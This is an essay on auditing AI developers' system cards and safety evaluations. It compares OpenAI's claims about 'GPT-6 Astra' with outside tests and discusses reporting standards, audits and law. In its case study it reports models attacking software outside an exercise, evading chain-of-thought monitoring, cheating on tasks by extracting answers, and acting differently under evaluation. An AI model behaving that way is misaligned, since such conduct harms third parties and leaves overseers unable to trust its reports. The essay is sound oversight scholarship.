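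Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for thorough reporting. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and for integrity (0.15), which covers how evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen reports scored 0 on integrity. The other three scored 1, but they mostly described arrangements for the people who provided human comparison scores, not for the evaluators.

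Outside evaluators disclosed only slightly more than developers did. Averaging the published scores gives 0.97 for the seven reports by outside organisations and 0.80 for the 13 by developers. All seven outside reports scored 0 on integrity, although payment and selection are among the first things a reader should want to know about an independent test. Reporting also varied within companies, with Google DeepMind's four reports averaging from 0.56 to 1.44.

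A three-point scale leaves out a lot of detail, and the scores reflect only what the evaluators disclosed. A developer's report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and gave a reason.

### Whether anyone could repeat or compare the result

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a public database, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that combines results that developers, leaderboards and independent evaluators have already published, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It covers AI benchmarks in general, not only safety tests. For each result, the database shows whether the published settings are enough to rerun the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

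An auditor could start with a claim such as "the model scored 99% on a mathematics test" and trace it to the exact version of the test, the scoring rule and the organisation that ran it. If another organisation got a different score, the auditor could see which settings differed. On one mathematics test, three organisations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

By June 2026 the database held 101,955 results (101,843 according to the abstract) for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues report that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the only settings required were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a model's results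 on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside organisations' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

A rate of exactly zero is suspicious. Much of the data comes from community contributions and copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a developer publishes in its system card might never reach the database. The figures are good evidence that readers of the database can't repeat most results, but weaker evidence about what developers have published elsewhere.

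The typical benchmark had a documentation score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields, but this headline figure mainly reflects how many benchmarks had not been matched to a detailed description. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a match. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a matched description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The unmatched benchmarks may be well documented elsewhere by their creators.

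Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Scores from different organisations differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where the database could compare them. Some of these differences may not be real because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, the software could mistake two different benchmarks for one. In a test sample, it was right about whether two names referred to the same benchmark only 77.4% of the time.

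### Complete reporting and sound evaluation

A developer could choose a benchmark that has little to do with weapons, use a poor elicitation method, and still meet nearly every STREAM criterion by describing both in full. McCaslin and colleagues say that a card can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

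Ghosh and colleagues make the same point about their own database. They fear "safetywashing", in which developers present a high documentation score as if it showed that the evaluation was rigorous. They award no grades or pass marks to discourage this, but admit that they cannot fully prevent it. Their concern is reasonable, since readers can similarly mistake a high AMSTAR 2 rating for proof that a review is accurate.

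An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and infer from poor reporting that a test was bad. A company might run an excellent test but publish little about it because the details would help someone make a weapon. An auditor would still be right to give that test a low mark for reporting.

Selective disclosure is harder to deal with than incomplete disclosure, because a reader may not know that anything is missing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) discuss it briefly in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper on models that anyone can download and modify. In January 2026, they examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. However, the analysis looked for safety-related keywords, and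 Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections offered only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, with no results for an auditor to check.

Chae and colleagues concede that developers have an incentive to present their models favourably and may disclose selectively. They argue that this would be harder if a model's card had to agree with its licence and acceptable-use policy. This seems unlikely to help much with test results, because licences and use policies set rules for users and do not contain scores. A developer could therefore leave a worrying result out of the card without contradicting either document. Their other suggestions, including third-party audits and independent benchmarks, are more promising because they produce evidence that the developer does not control.

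Better reporting forms alone will not reveal that a developer ran a test, disliked the result and never mentioned it. An assessor using STREAM scores only the tests that appear in a card, and Ghosh and colleagues' database contains only published results.

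## Checking a developer's summary against its evaluation results

An outsider with no special access can still check whether the claims at the top of a system card match the scores further down. The work resembles the first stage of auditing a review:

1. Copy each claim from the summary and find the score that should support it.
2. Compare the card with the developer's previous one, and list the evaluations that have disappeared or changed.
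3. Read the change log and, if possible, a saved copy of the original text.
4. Look for outside testers' results, including any that came out after the card.

Two cards can differ for innocent reasons. Developers retire tests that every new model passes, and an old model's score can change because the developer has updated the model. An auditor should look for the developer's explanation before recording a discrepancy.

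### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders were testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the model's safety, most of which compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. *Safety overview* (2026), a separate OpenAI web page, presents the summary to the public.

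Outside organizations have tested some of the same things. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the company's results on hacking tasks that use real software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the models attack a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers AISI's test of whether the models would attack systems outside their assignment. The table compares six shortened claims from OpenAI's summary with results for the two models.

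| Claim about Astra | Test | Sol | Astra | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at hacking | Irregular's easy tasks solved | 14% | 63% | Yes |
| | AISI's simulated network, completed runs solved | None | All | Yes |
| More resistant to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts (Gray Swan, an outside tester) | 27.0% | 8.5% | Yes |
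| Fewer harmful actions in workplace software | Tasks with a harmful outcome, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| Harder to monitor | Obeys instructions to alter its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% | Yes |
| About half as many serious flags for misbehaviour | Flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | The number does |
| Better at staying within its authorised scope | Attacks on a decoy system (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% | Yes |
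| | Completed attacks on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% | No |

The summary is accurate on most points, including the unwelcome finding that Astra has become harder to monitor. AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router let the models skip part of the intended route. Both are reasons to doubt that Astra could break into a real company as reliably, but they probably don't explain why it succeeded where Sol failed.

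The workplace result is also sound, although the size of the improvement depends on whether the agents have OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra, a reduction of 82%. Users normally get the model with the policy, and in that setting harmful outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a reduction of 63%.

OpenAI publishes enough detail for a reader to recompute its health scores. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the deduction, with an average answer of 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score should be 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500, or 64.7, which matches the published figure. On the older HealthBench test, a similar adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, beats Astra 58.7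 to 56.9 before the adjustment but loses 57.0 to 58.3 after it. OpenAI reports both sets of scores. It also disclosed that it had revised Astra's health scores on September 22 because of a misconfigured test.

### Fewer flags, or fewer detections

The claim that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol is numerically right but harder to interpret. OpenAI took past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. A monitoring system then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which includes misbehaviour such as using a password without permission. Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 69%. Neither model received any flags at level 4.

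However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The same card reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the missing flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor did not detect. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra misbehaving as to catch Sol. That would be a large drop, and OpenAI found that Astra's actions, viewed without its reasoning, were easier to judge than Sol's. An auditor would want the monitor's detection rate for each model on these tasks.

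Astra may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. It showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the exclusion only covers cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had the model for three days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

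OpenAI discusses these limitations in the body of the card and mentions some of them in the summary. The summary omits one unfavorable result, that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

### The outside test that disagreed

Part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope comes from a test that gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking problems, along with an easier target they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked this decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also did better than Sol when an automated reviewer or a warning blocked its path.

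AISI used a different temptation, a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the exercise, creating fake identities and contributing malicious code. OpenAI reported in the card that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The finding is missing from the summary, and the card has no comparison with Sol on this test.

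AISI published the comparison on September 28, in its own account. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% is higher than the card's 60 of 499 (12%), perhaps because the two figures cover different scenarios or count different actions. An auditor would need the run logs to reconcile them.

AISI's test has weaknesses too, since it involved no real systems and Astra often noticed signs of the simulation. Astra asked for permission in many runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. None of this makes OpenAI's figures wrong, but the evidence is too mixed to support the summary's heading, which says Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" without limiting the claim to OpenAI's own tests.

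### Tests and charts that disappeared

OpenAI dropped two older tests of hidden malicious instructions, called "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It said so in the card and reported harder tests in their place. An auditor should record this as a disclosed change with a good reason.

On September 9, OpenAI removed a chart about "metagaming", meaning that a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI said in the change log that the chart had caused confusion, and it added examples and clearer definitions. The revision may well have improved the card, but a reader needs a saved copy of the September 3 version to judge the removal.

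### Results that depend on a scoring rule

A developer can report a score correctly even when a different, equally explicit rule would have produced a very different score. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem while measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

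Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended on what to do with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
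| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester discards those runs. The model's 50% horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer or about the same length, depending on the rule. Discarding runs also leaves fewer tasks to measure, which is why METR's middle row has such a wide interval.

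METR did not consider any of its figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, since a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But for some risks, the ability to get around rules is itself a concern, so an auditor would want the cheating rate as well as the score.

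The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's results for five models on hacking exercises. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

METR's three figures measure ability, not safety, and METR published all of them, so they are not evidence that anyone hid a result. But if a developer had published only one, readers could not have known how much that figure depended on the rule.

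### Critics of developers' conclusions

Critics of system cards often accept the reported results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's card as thorough and honest about its limits. But it argues that some of the card's reassurance, especially its assessment of alignment risk as "very low", rests on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. The essay does not claim that the model is unsafe. Its criticism resembles the complaint about reviewers who rate their trials as badly biased but don't reflect those ratings in the abstract.

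A comparison with an earlier model can also carry a mistake forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise relies in part on an earlier judgement that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. Such comparisons are sensible up to a point, because a less capable model can usually do less damage. But an auditor then has to check the evidence on Fable 5 too, and a less capable model can still behave worse. Anthropic addresses possible worse behaviour separately, by reporting that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

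The blogger thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing level of safeguards, but thought the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down". An unreliable method can still lead to a correct conclusion, so auditors should judge the two separately.

Developers do correct their cards. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records a negligible correction to one score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another entry changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment from Anthropic's previous card. The company explained that the new wording matches the original commitment. The added word narrows the set of models the commitment covers, and anyone can check it against the earlier card. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one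 test. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.) The score stayed the same, but readers now know that the model could use more tokens than the card first implied.

OpenAI made a more substantial change to the Astra card six days after publication. It added that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results against the remaining failures. It did not indicate that a critic had prompted the change.

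Developers can also have a fair answer to an outside finding. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to reports about an AISI exercise that recorded 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had enabled live internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and its instructions named those networks and several forbidden systems. An auditor would need the exact instructions to decide how clearly they ruled out everything else. The auditor would also need the number of runs each model had before using the counts of two and 17 to rank the companies.

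### What METR saw, and on what terms

Some outside reviewers get more access than the public. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought and a setup guide. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR had accepted the same conditions for its earlier review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides understood the approval to be a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so it warns the public against treating the review as robust oversight.

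OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model does not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In its review, METR concluded that the model does not reach "Critical", a higher level. A model could be above "High" and below "Critical", so METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's claim but does not confirm it. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the general trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

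METR found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing things, it would probably also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks later, received fewer flags and was harder to monitor. It may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes. METR argues that nobody can settle the question by testing a model before release, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

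### What an auditor needs from inside the company

An auditor with access to the company's records could investigate a result that never reached the card. The most useful records would be:

- dated test plans, which show whether the developer set the scoring rule and the worrying score before seeing results
- run logs, which give the settings and outcome of every attempt, including crashed and repeated ones
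- lists of discarded runs with the reasons, which the auditor can test by checking whether similar runs got the same treatment
- records of computing use, which can reveal an evaluation that nobody mentioned

The computing records can serve as a rough substitute for a trial register. An auditor could draw a random sample of evaluation jobs from them and trace each one to a published result or a documented reason for leaving it out. If 10 of 100 jobs had neither, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Most of these unexplained jobs might be software tests that produced no meaningful result, so the auditor would still have to read the logs.

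In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to private material of this sort, including model internals, training processes, decision records and interviews with staff. They want audits to cover the whole company, because a developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor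 AAL-4 is feasible yet.

METR's review of Sol seems closest to AAL-1. A search for unreported evaluations would need something more like AAL-2, and the company could still defeat it by withholding the relevant records. An audit at that level would be better at finding carelessness and selective reporting than at finding determined fraud.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had revised some of its scores, updated several alignment tests and launched "dots", a set of always-on agents that use the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

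Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies. These organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposals would also restrict them through accreditation and a separate body to oversee auditors.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an auditor, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore overstate its evidence somewhat without breaking the law.

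The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate and document general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Its code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, but signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information. That fine covers only what a company tells the Commission, not everything it publishes in a system card.

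Illinois has also passed legislation, SB 315. When a law requires audits, how useful they are to the public will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can see and how much of the findings others can read.

### Secrecy, payment and judgement

Developers have good reason to keep hazardous test material secret, but an auditor mostly needs dates, settings, run counts and exclusions, which are rarely dangerous to publish. A developer that does withhold something can still let readers know it is missing. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety policy, for example, lists a redacted appendix in its table of contents.

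Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. The greater danger is that a developer could use its right to protect secrets to veto conclusions. A contract could limit the developer to removing confidential details and correcting factual errors, and let the auditor disclose any removals. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to separate correcting facts from influencing conclusions.

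Payment is a more serious problem. When the meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs had ties to one company, their conclusions were often more favourable than their results, and an AI auditor who hopes for repeat business could face similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. Public funding is one possibility, and AISI, part of the UK government, published a comparison unfavourable to OpenAI. But a tester the developer doesn't pay still needs access to its unreleased models, and the developer can refuse that access next time.

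The hardest objection to this kind of audit is that a conclusion about safety rests on judgement. In a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". An auditor can't calculate that conclusion from the results, but can check whether the developer considered all of them and whether it decided beforehand what evidence would change its conclusion. A second assessor could also write an independent conclusion from the same evidence without seeing the developer's.

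If the two disagree, the auditor should describe the disagreement as a disputed judgement. Two careful assessors could accept every figure in the Astra card and still disagree about whether the model is better aligned than Sol, because one gives more weight to OpenAI's decoy test and the other to AISI's simulation.
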